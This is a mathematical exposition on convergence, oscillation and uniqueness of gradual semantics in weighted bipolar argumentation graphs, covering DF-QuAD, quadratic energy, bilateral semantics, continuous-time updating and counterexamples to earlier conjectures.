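The reasoning relies on two ordinary conditions. First, parents of strength 0 must have no effect. Second, when an argument has as many attackers as supporters, its final strength must not be below its weight if every supporter is at least as strong as every attacker, or above its weight if every attacker is at least as strong as every supporter.

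Mossakowski and Neuhaus's family includes a graph with $k$ arguments of weight 1 and $k$ of weight 0, where each group attacks itself and supports the other. In the first round, each argument of weight 1 has $k$ attackers of strength 1 and only supporters of strength 0, so its strength falls to some value $p$. Each argument of weight 0 has $k$ supporters of strength 1 and only attackers of strength 0, so its strength rises to some value $q$.

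If the semantics is open-minded, a large enough $k$ brings $p$ close to 0 and $q$ close to 1. In the second round, the arguments of weight 1 have attackers of strength $p$ and stronger supporters of strength $q$, so they return to 1. The arguments of weight 0 have attackers of strength $q$ and weaker supporters of strength $p$, so they return to 0. All strengths now equal their starting values, so the cycle repeats forever.

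The oscillation requires only $p\le q$, so a semantics that meets the two conditions and converges on every graph must keep $p$ above $q$ for every $k$. If it also treats attack and support symmetrically, then $q=1-p$, and no number of perfect attackers can bring a certain claim down to 1/2.

Max Euler-based limits the effect of attacks much more than this requires, since it leaves a claim of weight 1 at 1 whatever attacks it. The top aggregate with DF-QuAD's linear influence step gets much closer to the limit. It has $p=1-1/\kappa$ and $q=1/\kappa$, so $\kappa$ must exceed 2, and by the slope condition any $\kappa$ above 2 is enough. At $\kappa=2.1$, one perfect attacker can lower a claim from 0.9 to 0.471, compared with 0.857 under max Euler-based. But the contraction factor rises to 0.95, so guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes 142 rounds instead of ten.

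This reasoning does not apply to the h-categorizer on graphs with only attacks, because the oscillating graph needs supports. The h-categorizer converges on every such graph, and enough attackers can still bring any argument's strength close to 0.

### Should many weak arguments count?

*Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Potyka and Booth, 2024) points out a drawback of the existing open-minded semantics: even very weak arguments can overwhelm an initial weight if there are enough of them. For instance, 300 attackers of strength 0.01 sum to 3, which reduces a claim from 0.9 to 0.09 under quadratic energy. The paper's own example is a film whose reviewers mostly call the acting okay. Many such reviews shouldn't add up to the verdict that the acting was great.

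One of two proposed ways to limit this is *absolute conservativeness*, which requires that an argument's strength never exceed the larger of its weight and its strongest supporter's strength, and never fall below the smaller of its weight and 1 minus its strongest attacker's strength. This is very strict. For example, if one argument of weight 0.5 supports another of weight 0.5, the support is not allowed to raise the second argument's strength. None of the five formulas meets this requirement.

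*Relative conservativeness* only requires that a claim's strength move from its weight towards 0 or 1 by a limited fraction of the distance, with the limit set by the strongest attacker or supporter. In the simplest version, attackers of strength 0.01 can remove at most 1% of a claim's weight, so the claim above would stay at 0.891 or higher.

Potyka and Booth list DF-QuAD as relatively conservative, which can't be right. Their proof assumes that a product of terms $1-s_j$ is at least as large as its smallest factor, but multiplying that factor by other numbers below 1 gives a smaller result. Under DF-QuAD, the three hundred weak attackers reduce the claim to $0.9\times0.99^{300}\approx0.044$.

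Their new *CRC* semantics does combine relative conservativeness with open-mindedness. It keeps DF-QuAD's influence step but uses the aggregate

$$A_i=\frac{S_i^+M_i^+-S_i^-M_i^-}{S_i^++S_i^-},$$

where $S_i^+$ and $S_i^-$ are the total support and attack, and $M_i^+$ and $M_i^-$ are the strengths of the strongest supporter and attacker. The aggregate always lies between $-M_i^-$ and $M_i^+$, and the totals determine where.

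CRC is open-minded, so it must oscillate on some graphs. With one attacker of strength $a$ and one supporter of strength $s$, its aggregate simplifies to $s-a$, the same as DF-QuAD's. The pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 therefore oscillates as before, and so do two claims that are both certain and attack each other.

Their other proposal, *TAC*, satisfies absolute conservativeness. It uses the top aggregate $A_i$ and returns $\min(w_i,1+A_i)$ if $A_i$ is negative and $\max(w_i,A_i)$ otherwise. Two rivals of weight 0.9 then alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. The same happens to any two rivals whose weights add up to more than 1, while DF-QuAD fails to converge on two rivals only if both weights are exactly 1. Limiting what weak arguments can do is therefore separate from convergence, which depends on how strongly an update responds to a change.

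### Giving each argument two degrees

Wang and Shen avoid the conflict between open-mindedness and convergence by giving each argument two degrees. The *acceptability* degree $\sigma^+$ depends on the argument's weight and supporters, and the *rejectability* degree $\sigma^-$ depends only on its attackers. Wang and Shen (2024) introduced the rejectability degree in *Bilateral Gradual Semantics for Weighted Argumentation*, and two years later they extended the idea to graphs with supports.

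When an argument attacks or supports another, what counts is its acceptability, reduced by its rejectability. Call this its *force*:

$$h=\frac{\sigma^+}{1+\sigma^-}.$$

If $S_i$ stands for the combined force of an argument's supporters and $A_i$ for that of its attackers, the two degrees are

$$\sigma_i^+=w_i+(1-w_i)\frac{S_i}{1+S_i},\qquad \sigma_i^-=\frac{A_i}{1+A_i}.$$

Updating starts with every acceptability at the initial weight and every rejectability at 0. The three semantics differ only in how they combine the forces:

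- The *quality-based* version takes the largest force.
- The *cardinality-based* version takes the number of live parents on that side plus their average force. A parent is live if its acceptability is above 0.
- The *hybrid* version takes the number of live parents plus the sum of their forces.

When two claims of weight 1 attack each other, their DF-QuAD scores alternate forever between 1 and 0. Under the quality-based version, both keep an acceptability of 1 because neither has a supporter. The rejectability equation becomes $\sigma^-=1/(2+\sigma^-)$, whose positive solution is $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. Updating from 0 gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.417 and 0.414, so each claim ends with an (acceptability, rejectability) pair of (1, 0.414). If "buy" has weight 0.9 and "sell" has weight 0.6, they end at (0.9, 0.299) and (0.6, 0.409).

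The self-attacking pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 converges too, to (0.927, 0.399) and (0.459, 0.266).

### Why the three versions converge

Wang and Shen state that all three versions converge on every graph and that the equations for each have only one solution, but their paper doesn't print the proofs. The convergence claims are correct, and we can check them by following the forces alone. Substituting the two degrees into the definition of force gives

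$$h_i'=\frac{w_i+S_i}{1+S_i}\cdot\frac{1+A_i}{1+2A_i}$$

for an argument's force after an update. Write $q=(1-w_i)/(1+S_i)$, which lies between 0 and 1, so that the first factor is $1-q$.

In the quality-based version, $S_i$ and $A_i$ are maxima. If no force changes by more than $e$, neither do they. For small changes, taking the slopes in $S_i$ and $A_i$ shows that the new force changes by at most $e$ times

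$$q\cdot\frac{1}{1+S_i}\cdot\frac{1+A_i}{1+2A_i}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{(1+2A_i)^2}.$$

None of the fractions exceeds 1, so the expression is at most $q+(1-q)=1$. It is below 1 whenever $A_i$ is positive. If $A_i$ is 0 in both of the states we compare, only the first term matters, and that term is below 1 whenever $S_i$ is positive. Any two different lists of forces therefore move strictly closer together. As with the MLP-based formula at in-degree 4, this ensures that every start converges to the same limit, but it doesn't guarantee how fast.

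Convergence can be slow. If an argument of weight 0 supports itself and starts at 1, its value runs through 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The ratio of each value to the previous one approaches 1, so no fixed factor below 1 bounds it.

The count makes the other two versions respond much less to small changes. Once an argument has $n$ live supporters, $S_i$ is at least $n$, and the slope in $S_i$ contains the factor $1/(1+S_i)^2$. In the hybrid version, if the forces of all $n$ supporters change by $e$, $S_i$ can change by $ne$, but $n/(1+n)^2$ never exceeds 1/4. The corresponding limit for attackers is $n/(1+2n)^2\le1/9$. A live attacker also reduces the first limit to 1/6, so the update is a contraction with a factor of at most 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18, about 0.28. The cardinality-based version has the same bound.

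This calculation assumes that the set of live arguments no longer changes. When updating starts from the initial weights, live arguments stay live, so the set can only grow, and it stops growing after at most as many rounds as there are arguments. After six more rounds, every force is within 0.001 of its final value.

The uniqueness theorems for the cardinality-based and hybrid versions, however, need an extra condition. If two arguments of weight 0 support each other, the equations have two solutions. In one, both arguments have acceptability 0 and neither is live. In the other, both are live and their common acceptability satisfies $x=(1+x)/(2+x)$, which gives $x \approx 0.618$. If every weight is positive, every argument is live in any solution, and the solution is unique by the contraction principle.

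The semantics remains defined, because updating from the initial weights gives 0. Still, raising both weights to 0.001 makes the two claims jump to 0.618. The quality-based version is more sensible here, because it raises two mutually supporting claims of weight $w$ to $\sqrt w$. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1, whereas DF-QuAD raises the same claims to 1.

### The experiment

Wang and Shen tested their semantics on a benchmark of random graphs from earlier work by Potyka. It has 30 sets of 100 graphs, with 100 arguments per graph in the first set and 3,000 in the last. They stopped updating when every value changed by less than 0.0001. Of the three versions, the quality-based one usually needed the most rounds, but never more than 13. All three took about a tenth of a second on a laptop for a graph with 3,000 arguments.

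The number of rounds hardly depended on the size of the graph. This is expected for the cardinality-based and hybrid versions, because their bound of 5/18 doesn't depend on size. The quality-based version can need more than the 13 rounds seen on these random graphs. Two claims of weight 0.01 that support each other need 30 rounds under the same stopping rule. In large random graphs, most arguments probably have enough weight or enough attackers for the updates to shrink errors quickly.

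### What the second degree costs

Wang and Shen argue that people also judge positive and negative evidence separately, citing 1997 psychological work by Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson. They think the older semantics fail to converge because subtracting attack from support makes the values change too much from round to round. They check their semantics against 23 principles from the literature, one of which is that an attacker of strength 0 has no effect. The hybrid and cardinality-based versions each violate two. The quality-based version violates eight, mostly because it ignores all but the strongest parents.

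A second number can also be useful. DF-QuAD gives a strength of 0.5 both to an undisputed claim of weight 0.5 and to a claim of the same weight with one perfect supporter and one perfect attacker. The quality-based version gives (0.5, 0) to the first and (0.75, 0.5) to the second, which shows that the second is controversial.

The most obvious drawback is that an attack never lowers the acceptability of its target. "Buy" and "sell" keep acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, as if they were unrelated. Anyone who ranks claims by acceptability alone will miss the dispute.

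Attacks do count through the force, but not for much. Rejectability never exceeds 1, so attacks can at most halve an argument's force. Consider once more the claim of weight 0.9 with 1, 10 or 100 attackers of weight 0.9:

| Version | Rejectability (1, 10, 100 attackers) | Force (1, 10, 100 attackers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-based | 0.474, 0.474, 0.474 | 0.611, 0.611, 0.611 |
| Cardinality-based | 0.655, 0.916, 0.990 | 0.544, 0.470, 0.452 |
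| Hybrid | 0.655, 0.950, 0.995 | 0.544, 0.462, 0.451 |

In the last two versions, rejectability can approach 1. Wang and Shen call this a form of open-mindedness and criticize the max Euler-based semantics for lacking it. That is fair for the rejectability degree, but the force is what affects other arguments, and a thousand perfect attackers can't push the force of this claim below 0.45, so the old limit on how far a strength can fall still applies within the calculation.

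Force also violates one of the two ordinary conditions from the oscillation argument, that an argument keeps its weight when its support and attack balance. In the quality-based version, if the strongest supporter and strongest attacker of an argument with weight $w$ both have force $x$, the argument's own force is $(w+x)/(1+2x)$, which is closer to 1/2 than $w$ is.

The count causes a further problem in the hybrid and cardinality-based versions. A single live attacker, however weak, makes $A_i$ greater than 1 and so raises rejectability from 0 to more than 0.5. For example, an unattacked attacker of weight 0.001 gives a rejectability of 0.5002, although one of weight 0 has no effect. A supporter of weight 0.001 likewise moves a claim more than halfway from its weight to 1. Potyka and Booth worried about large numbers of weak arguments, but in these versions one weak argument is enough to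 cause a large change. Refuting the attacker barely lowers rejectability, because the attacker still counts as live. The quality-based version avoids these problems and gives a rejectability of 0.001 for the attacker of weight 0.001.

Anyone who needs one verdict per claim has to merge the two degrees, which Wang and Shen leave to future work. The choice of rule can change which claim ranks higher. Under the hybrid version, a claim of weight 0.9 with one unattacked attacker of weight 0.5 ends with acceptability 0.9 and rejectability 0.6, while an unattacked claim of weight 0.5 ends with 0.5 and 0. The attacked claim ranks higher if we compare forces (0.56 to 0.50) but lower if we subtract rejectability from acceptability (0.3 to 0.5).

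## Does updating in continuous time remove the oscillation?

The pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 oscillates because every update overshoots. A natural remedy is to move each strength only part of the way towards its new value, then recompute, then move again. If the moves become smaller and smaller, the rounds turn into a differential equation:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=F_i(s)-s_i,\qquad s_i(0)=w_i.$$

Here $F_i(s)$ is the strength that the update function gives argument $i$ when the current strengths are $s$. Each strength moves towards that value at a speed equal to the remaining distance. This is the *continuous version* of a semantics, and its result is the limit of the strengths as $t$ grows, if there is one. The time $t$ tracks the progress of the calculation and is unrelated to the order in which people put forward their arguments.

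*Continuous Dynamical Systems for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) introduced continuous-time updating along with the quadratic energy semantics. That semantics began as a differential equation, and its update formula describes the state in which the strengths stop changing. A companion paper, *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018), compares the equation to three forces acting on each strength: attackers push it towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and gravity pulls it back to its initial weight.

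The window dispute without a cycle has an exact solution under DF-QuAD. Cara stays at 0.5. Ben's strength is $0.3+0.3e^{-t}$, which falls smoothly from 0.6 to 0.3. Ann's is

$$a(t)=0.56+0.24\,(1-t)\,e^{-t}.$$

It starts at 0.8, falls to 0.528 at $t=2$ while Ben's account is still too strong, and then rises to 0.56. The rounds gave 0.8, 0.32 and 0.56, so updating in continuous time makes the dip much shallower but doesn't remove it.

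### Four results about the continuous version

Potyka proves four things about it in the 2018 report.

First, the equation has exactly one solution on every graph if the update function is Lipschitz continuous. The original paper required a continuous derivative, which DF-QuAD lacks at $A_i=0$. The tutorial suggests squaring the strengths inside DF-QuAD's products to make the derivative continuous, but the later result makes this unnecessary. The solution keeps every strength between 0 and 1, because a strength of 0 can't fall and a strength of 1 can't rise.

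Second, if the strengths converge, their limit is a fixed point of the ordinary update function. Otherwise some strength would keep moving in one direction at a nearly constant speed and eventually leave the interval from 0 to 1. Updating in continuous time therefore affects which fixed point the calculation reaches, and whether it reaches one, but adds no new fixed points.

Third, on an acyclic graph the continuous version always converges, and to the same strengths as the single pass in topological order.

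The fourth result concerns contractions. If the update function is a contraction and the continuous version converges, both versions have the same limit. The second condition turns out to be unnecessary. Let $e$ be the largest error at some moment, and suppose that argument $i$ has it, with $s_i=s_i^*+e$. A contraction with factor $\lambda$ gives $F_i(s)\le s_i^*+\lambda e$, so

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}\le-(1-\lambda)\,e.$$

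The same holds with the signs reversed if $s_i$ is too low. The largest error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(1-\lambda)t}$, so the continuous version converges. All the in-degree limits from the discrete case still apply. With $\lambda=1/2$, every strength is within 0.001 of its final value by $t=14$.

The h-categorizer's convergence guarantee also holds in continuous time. The ratio proof still works if we replace the limits of the even and odd rounds with the highest and lowest levels to which each strength keeps returning.

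Potyka also suspected something stronger, that whenever the rounds converge, the continuous version converges to the same strengths. Three arguments are enough to refute this. Suppose a rumour has weight 0 and supports itself, since people repeat it because they have heard it. A witness of weight 0.5 supports it as well, and a passport stamp of weight 1 attacks the witness's account by placing her abroad. In the first round of DF-QuAD, the rumour rises to 0.5 and the witness drops to 0, and then nothing changes any more. In continuous time, the witness's strength fades as $0.5e^{-t}$ and the rumour $r$ obeys

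$$\frac{dr}{dt}=0.5\,e^{-t}\,(1-r),$$

which takes it to $1-e^{-0.5}\approx0.393$. Both answers are fixed points, because the rumour can sustain itself at any level once the witness has gone. It keeps whatever it gained while she still counted, and the two procedures let her count for different amounts.

### Rounds as a coarse approximation

Computers solve most such equations approximately. The simplest way is *Euler's method*, which picks a step size $\delta$ and repeatedly computes

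$$s\leftarrow s+\delta\,(F(s)-s).$$

With $\delta=1$, the old strengths cancel and the rule becomes $s\leftarrow F(s)$. Ordinary updating is therefore Euler's method with a step of 1, which is large given that the strengths can change completely within one unit of time.

On the pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 under DF-QuAD, the two strengths always add up to 1, and near the fixed point $a\approx0.643$ a full update multiplies the error by −1.8. A step of $\delta$ keeps a share $1-\delta$ of the old error and adds $-1.8\delta$ of it, so it multiplies the error by $1-2.8\delta$. This factor lies between −1 and 1 if

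$$\delta<\frac{2}{2.8}\approx0.714.$$

Below that value the strengths converge from any start, since the update is even gentler when $a$ is under 1/2. Potyka plots this example for four step sizes. The numbers below come from the formula and agree with the description of the plots, where the swings weaken at step sizes of 0.9 and 0.8 but die out only at 0.5.

| Step size | Error factor near the fixed point | Strength of $a$ in the long run |
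|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.80 | alternates between 1 and 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.52 | alternates between 0.877 and 0.287 |
| 0.8 | −1.24 | alternates between 0.817 and 0.427 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | converges to 0.643 |

The exact solution is $a(t)=0.643+0.257e^{-2.8t}$, which does not overshoot. Under quadratic energy, the slope at the fixed point is about −1.14, so any step below roughly 0.94 makes small errors shrink.

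The remedy also works for Mossakowski and Neuhaus's whole family of oscillating graphs, with $k$ arguments of weight $v$ in one group and $k$ of weight $w$ in the other. The gap $d$ between the two groups' strengths now obeys

$$\frac{dd}{dt}=f(v,-kd)-f(w,kd)-d.$$

The right side falls as $d$ rises, so it is zero at exactly one value of $d$, and $d$ moves steadily towards that value from either side. The aggregates then settle, and so do the strengths. This is the basis for Potyka's claim in the 2019 conference abstract that continuous versions can avoid divergence without giving up open-mindedness, and the claim was right for the graphs known at the time.

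For serious calculations, Potyka recommends the classical *Runge–Kutta method* (RK4) over Euler's method. RK4 evaluates the update function four times per step and combines the results, and halving its step usually cuts the error to about a sixteenth. *Attractor*, his Java library, includes both methods and reads graphs from plain text files. It treats ordinary updating as Euler's method with step 1, so a user can compare ordinary and continuous updating on the same graph.

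The tutorial calls a Runge–Kutta step of 0.01 safe for quadratic energy, and advises anyone in doubt to run the calculation again with 0.005 and compare. (The sample code passes a step of `10e-2`, which Java reads as 0.1. That is probably still small enough for most graphs, but it isn't 0.01.)

The library can also plot the strengths over time. In Potyka's stock example, "sell" first gains a little strength from an expert who thinks the new phone cost too much, then declines as the attacks on that expert's argument take effect. A user who sees only the final number would not know that the case for selling was stronger earlier.

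### A test with eigenvalues

The slope of −1.8 was enough for the pair because everything happened along one line. Larger graphs need the matrix $J$ of all slopes at the fixed point, whose entry $J_{ij}$ says how much the new strength of argument $i$ changes per unit change in argument $j$. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* works this matrix out for the h-categorizer, where an attacker $j$ of $i$ contributes

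$$J_{ij}=-\frac{w_i}{(1+\sum_k s_k)^2}=-\frac{s_i^2}{w_i},$$

with the sum over the attackers of $i$. (The second form uses the fixed-point equation.) For "buy" and "sell" with weights of 0.9, both entries are −0.36, the same 36% that gave the error left after each round.

Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $J$ belongs to a pattern of small errors across the arguments. One round multiplies that pattern by $\mu$, and a step of size $\delta$ multiplies it by $1+\delta(\mu-1)$. In continuous time the pattern grows or shrinks at the rate $\mu-1$. A complex eigenvalue comes with its mirror image, and the errors of such a pair rotate through the arguments while they grow or shrink. The test for whether small errors die out is therefore

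- for ordinary rounds, that every $|\mu|$ is below 1;
- for continuous time, that every $\mu$ has a real part below 1.

The second condition is much weaker. If $\mu=p+iq$ has a real part $p$ below 1, Euler's method also works for that pattern, as long as

$$\delta<\frac{2(1-p)}{(1-p)^2+q^2}.$$

For $\mu=-1.8$ this gives 0.714 again.

An example from the tutorial shows that the step may have to be much smaller. Potyka defines a graph called Cycle($k$), in which an argument of weight 1 supports $k$ arguments of weight 0, each of these supports $k$ further arguments of weight 0, and all of the last group attack the first argument. His plots show the continuous version of quadratic energy swinging with decreasing amplitude for $k=3$ and $k=10$, and the swings take longer for the larger graph. At the fixed point for $k=10$, the first argument has a strength of 0.224, and the eigenvalues are −1.69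 and the complex pair $0.84\pm1.46i$ (plus zeros). When the arguments update in rounds, the three corresponding patterns of deviation from the fixed point each grow by 69% per round. In continuous time all three shrink, but those of the complex pair shrink at a rate of only 0.16. Euler's method needs a step below 0.14, so a step of 0.5, which worked for the pair of arguments with weights 0.9 and 0.1, would still produce lasting oscillations here.

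No step size can stabilise a fixed point that has an eigenvalue with real part above 1. If that eigenvalue is real, the strengths move away from the fixed point without rotating. This happens in the debate about buying a stock, whose balanced fixed point under DF-QuAD gives both profit claims 0.643 and both management claims 0.357. Errors that the two camps share have eigenvalue −1.8, and smaller steps make them shrink. Errors that favour one camp have eigenvalue +1.8, and they grow at any step size. If the case for buying is slightly stronger, its two claims support each other and weaken their rivals, which increases the advantage. The strengths still settle, but the graph has several possible verdicts. An exact tie converges to the balanced strengths, while the slightest difference in the weights leads to a different fixed point where one camp has won.

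A complex pair of eigenvalues with a real part above 1 is worse, because the errors rotate as they grow and the strengths may have no other fixed point to converge to.

### What the experiments and the theory had established

When writing his 2018 report and the tutorial, Potyka knew of no graph on which a continuous version fails to converge. The main evidence came from the benchmark of 3,000 random graphs in Potyka's original paper, which Wang and Shen later reused. The large graphs have tens of thousands of edges. The program stopped once no strength was changing faster than 0.0001 per unit of time. In the tutorial, Potyka reports that quadratic energy converged on many of these cyclic graphs, usually within seconds, and that the running time grew no faster than the square of the graph's size.

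The benchmark is good evidence about speed on ordinary cyclic graphs, but weaker evidence about whether convergence can fail, because random edges are unlikely to produce large groups that all attack the same targets in a fixed order.

Some applications need cyclic graphs. *An Empirical Study of Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks for Truth Discovery* (Potyka and Booth, 2024) evaluates sources and their claims together, where a trustworthy source makes its claims more believable and believable claims make a source more trustworthy. Wang and Shen (2026) cite this work and others as evidence that continuous versions resolve many cases of divergence, but they describe the theory of when these versions converge as "largely unknown".

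In the tutorial, Potyka argues informally that without supports, no strength can exceed its initial weight, so oscillations on a cycle of attacks must eventually die out. More generally, he expects every strength to peak at some point, after which the swings should shrink. He describes this as a feeling and leaves a proof or counterexample to future work.

The conclusion is correct for a single ring of arguments, because quadratic energy is a contraction when every argument has only one parent. But the reason given doesn't establish it, because a ceiling on the strengths limits the size of the swings without ensuring that they die out.

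### A ring of five groups

Take fifty arguments of weight 1 in five groups of ten. Every member of the first group attacks every member of the second, the second attacks the third in the same way, and so on, until the fifth attacks the first. There are no supports. Under quadratic energy, a member of a group whose ten attackers have strength $x$ gets the new strength

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+(10x)^2}.$$

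Setting every argument's strength to 0.2 gives a fixed point, since $1/(1+4)=0.2$, and it is the only one. At any fixed point, the members of a group have equal strengths because they have the same weight and the same attackers. Going once around the ring applies the decreasing function $g$ five times to a group's strength. This composition is also decreasing, so it has at most one fixed point.

The slope of $g$ at 0.2 is −40/25 = −1.6. So if one group is too strong by a small amount $e$, an update makes the next group too weak by $1.6e$. For an error pattern to come back multiplied by $\mu$ in every group, the errors $e_1,\dots,e_5$ must satisfy $\mu e_i=-1.6\,e_{i-1}$ all the way round, and therefore

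$$\mu^5=-1.6^5.$$

This equation has five solutions: −1.6, the pair $-0.49\pm1.52i$, and the pair $1.29\pm0.94i$. The other 45 eigenvalues are zero and correspond to differences between members of the same group, which fade as $e^{-t}$. The pair $1.29\pm0.94i$ has a real part above 1, so in continuous time the corresponding errors grow at a rate of 0.29. They complete one rotation in about 6.7 units of time and become about seven times as large in that time.

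Since the strengths can't settle anywhere else, they must keep moving. In a numerical solution that starts with some groups high and others low, every group is soon swinging repeatedly between about 0.03 and 0.83, roughly once every ten units of time. At one moment the five strengths are about 0.59, 0.03, 0.74, 0.11 and 0.20, in the order in which the groups attack. Two units later the same values reappear two places further along the ring.

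This happens because groups in an odd ring can't alternate between strong and weak all the way round. With four groups, the first and third could be strong and the second and fourth weak, but with five, two neighbours must always break the pattern. Here the fifth group, at 0.20, is rising because its attackers are weak, and it is about to weaken the first. Once the first is weak, the second can rise and weaken the third, and so on without end. The same mechanism occurs in genes that switch each other off in a ring.

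Not every start leads to this oscillation. If all fifty strengths begin equal, they stay equal and converge to 0.2, because equal errors correspond to the eigenvalue −1.6. The standard procedure therefore converges, since it starts from the initial weights, which are all 1. But a randomly chosen start has probability zero of converging.

A small inequality in the weights is enough to prevent convergence. If one group has weight 0.99 instead of 1, then in a linear approximation the strengths come within about 0.003 of their fixed point by $t=4$ and then spiral outwards, until they are off by 0.1 around $t=16$. A difference of 0.0001 would be more misleading. The strengths would come so close to the fixed point that a program with the benchmark's stopping rule would halt and report 0.2 for every argument, even though the strengths would move away from 0.2 in a longer run.

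### How large must the groups be?

The size of ten only makes the arithmetic easy. For quadratic energy with attacks only, let $A$ be the total attack on an argument at the fixed point. If all its attackers become 1% stronger, its new strength falls by

$$\frac{2A^2}{1+A^2}\ \text{percent},$$

which is always less than 2. In a ring of equal groups, this percentage is the size of all five non-zero eigenvalues. The critical pair has that size times cos 36° ≈ 0.81 as its real part, so the oscillation starts once the percentage exceeds 1.24. Working backwards through the fixed-point equation, this happens when the number of arguments per group times their weight exceeds about 3.33. Groups of four are enough at weight 1, and groups of seven at weight 0.5.

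The same calculation explains why the swings in Cycle($k$) always shrank. It has only three stages, and each again magnifies a percentage change by less than 2. The critical pair for three stages lies at an angle of 60°, so its real part stays below 2 × cos 60° = 1. Errors near the fixed point therefore never grow, however large the groups are.

Under the h-categorizer, a 1% change in the attackers changes the target by less than 1%, which fits its general guarantee. DF-QuAD has no such limit, because its product becomes more sensitive as the number of attackers grows. In a five-group ring with weights of 1, three arguments per group are enough to make errors grow, at a rate of 0.13. With eleven arguments per group, errors grow even in a three-group ring, though very slowly.

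### Failure from the initial weights

A small extension of Cycle(10) answers the remaining objection that the ring converges when its weights are equal, and that the verdict only has to exist for the standard start. It adds one more group, so that the first argument supports ten arguments, these support ten more, those support a final ten, and the final ten attack the first argument. The first argument has weight 1 and the other thirty have weight 0.

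Such a graph could represent a self-defeating forecast. The claim that a new bypass will be free of traffic supports various predictions that drivers will choose it. These support predictions of heavier traffic, which in turn support predictions of jams. The predictions of jams count against the original claim.

Under quadratic energy, the only fixed point gives the first argument a strength of 0.157. There are now four stages, and the critical pair of eigenvalues lies at 45° to the real axis. Their real part is about 1.24, which is 0.24 above the threshold of 1, so errors grow at a rate of about 0.24.

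The standard start can't reach this fixed point either, which follows from the signs of the errors. The first argument starts above its fixed-point strength and the other three stages start below theirs. An edge between two stages is *unsettled* if the source's current error pushes the target towards the opposite side of the target's fixed-point strength. At the start, only the edge from the first argument to the second stage is unsettled, because the first argument is too strong and pushes the second stage up while that stage is too low.

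A stage can cross its fixed-point strength only when the edge into it is unsettled. The crossing settles that edge and unsettles the next one, so exactly one edge is always unsettled, and its position moves around the ring. When each stage's errors are suitably scaled, the growing pair accounts for at least 38% of the total size of any arrangement of errors with one unsettled edge. Whenever the strengths come close to the fixed point, this share grows and drives them away again. The strengths therefore can't converge, and the verdict from the initial weights is undefined.

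Thirteen arguments are enough for this failure, since groups of four also give a pair with a real part slightly above 1, though groups of three don't.

Potyka's advice is still useful for programs that may be given such graphs. He suggests a time limit of, say, 30 seconds, after which the program lists the arguments whose strengths are still changing and plots those strengths. If a strength only swings between 0.8 and 0.9, one can still conclude that the argument is fairly strong. In the ring of five groups of ten, strengths swing between 0.03 and 0.83, so one can conclude very little.

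## Can one graph have several graded verdicts?

The bypass forecast has only one fixed point, and the calculation never reaches it. Other graphs have several fixed points that a calculation can reach. Researchers first argued about multiple fixed points in connection with online debates.

### Votes and a conjecture

Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, introduced the vote-based weights $v^+/(v^++v^-+\epsilon)$ in 2011 for debates on social networks. In the version of their semantics that later work studied most, the strengths solve

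$$s_i=w_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Att}(i)}(1-s_j).$$

DF-QuAD gives the same equations on any graph without supports, because its aggregate is then the product minus 1 and $w_i+w_i(\prod-1)=w_i\prod$. Results about either semantics on these graphs therefore apply to both.

Eğilmez, Martins and Leite, in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*, let people vote on attacks as well as arguments. In their example, the claim that governments should ban smoking has a weight of 0.5 and is attacked by the argument "I like turtles", which 19 of 20 voters endorse. Without votes on attacks, the claim drops to 0.02. But only 4 of 40 voters accept this as an objection to the ban. When their votes on the attack are counted, the claim ends at 0.35, close to the 0.39 it would have without the turtle argument.

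Eğilmez and colleagues want every debate to have exactly one solution, because users who have worked hard on a debate must get some outcome and will not be happy to hear that every argument is true in one solution or another. They also want small changes in the votes to cause only small changes in the outcome, since otherwise nobody could follow the trend of a debate.

Leite and Martins proved that a solution always exists if the operations in the equations are continuous and meet a few common-sense conditions. As before, the solution is not unique for two rivals of weight 1. Eğilmez and colleagues write that such cases arise only in extremely symmetrical debates where all votes are positive, and that a single negative vote restores uniqueness. The constant $\epsilon$ also restores it, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, each rival's strength approaches 0.5.

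However, that negative vote has a drastic effect. Suppose "buy" and "sell" each have 100 votes for and none against, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Both strengths are then almost exactly 0.5. After one vote against "sell", its strength falls to 0.010 and that of "buy" rises to 0.990. The solution is unique in both cases, but one vote in 201 has decided the debate, an outcome Eğilmez and colleagues wanted to rule out.

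For larger graphs, Leite and Martins proved uniqueness if every argument's weight times its number of attackers is below 1. This is the contraction condition again, and it is strict: an argument of weight 0.95 may have only one attacker. They conjectured that the solution is unique even without this condition, as long as $\epsilon$ keeps the weights below 1, and Eğilmez and colleagues expected the same. In *On the Efficient Implementation of Social Abstract Argumentation* (2014), Correia, Cruz and Leite still called the conjecture strongly believed but unproven.

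### Four arguments are enough

The conjecture is false. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2018) proves that the solution is unique on graphs with up to three arguments and gives a counterexample with four.

They write out the proof for three arguments that all attack each other and say that the other cases are similar. Multiplying each equation by one minus the strength on its left side gives

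$$s_i(1-s_i)=w_i\,(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3).$$

The product on the right is the same for all three arguments. Any two rivals' strengths add up to less than 1, so at most one of the three can reach 1/2. We can therefore write the other two strengths as functions of $s_1$, the strength of the argument with the largest weight, leaving the single equation $s_1=f(s_1)$. The function $f$ is convex and equals $w_1$ at both 0 and 1. Since $w_1$ is below 1, the curve of $f$ crosses the diagonal exactly once.

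In the counterexample, arguments $a$ and $c$ each attack $b$ and $d$, and $b$ and $d$ each attack $a$ and $c$. These are *opposing groups*, two sets of arguments in which every member of each attacks every member of the other. Each argument has one positive vote and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so every weight is 1/1.1, about 0.909. Amgoud and colleagues find three solutions, each of which ranks the arguments differently. The first gives 0.889 to $a$ and $c$ and 0.011 to $b$ and $d$, the second swaps these values between the groups, and the third gives all four arguments 0.366.

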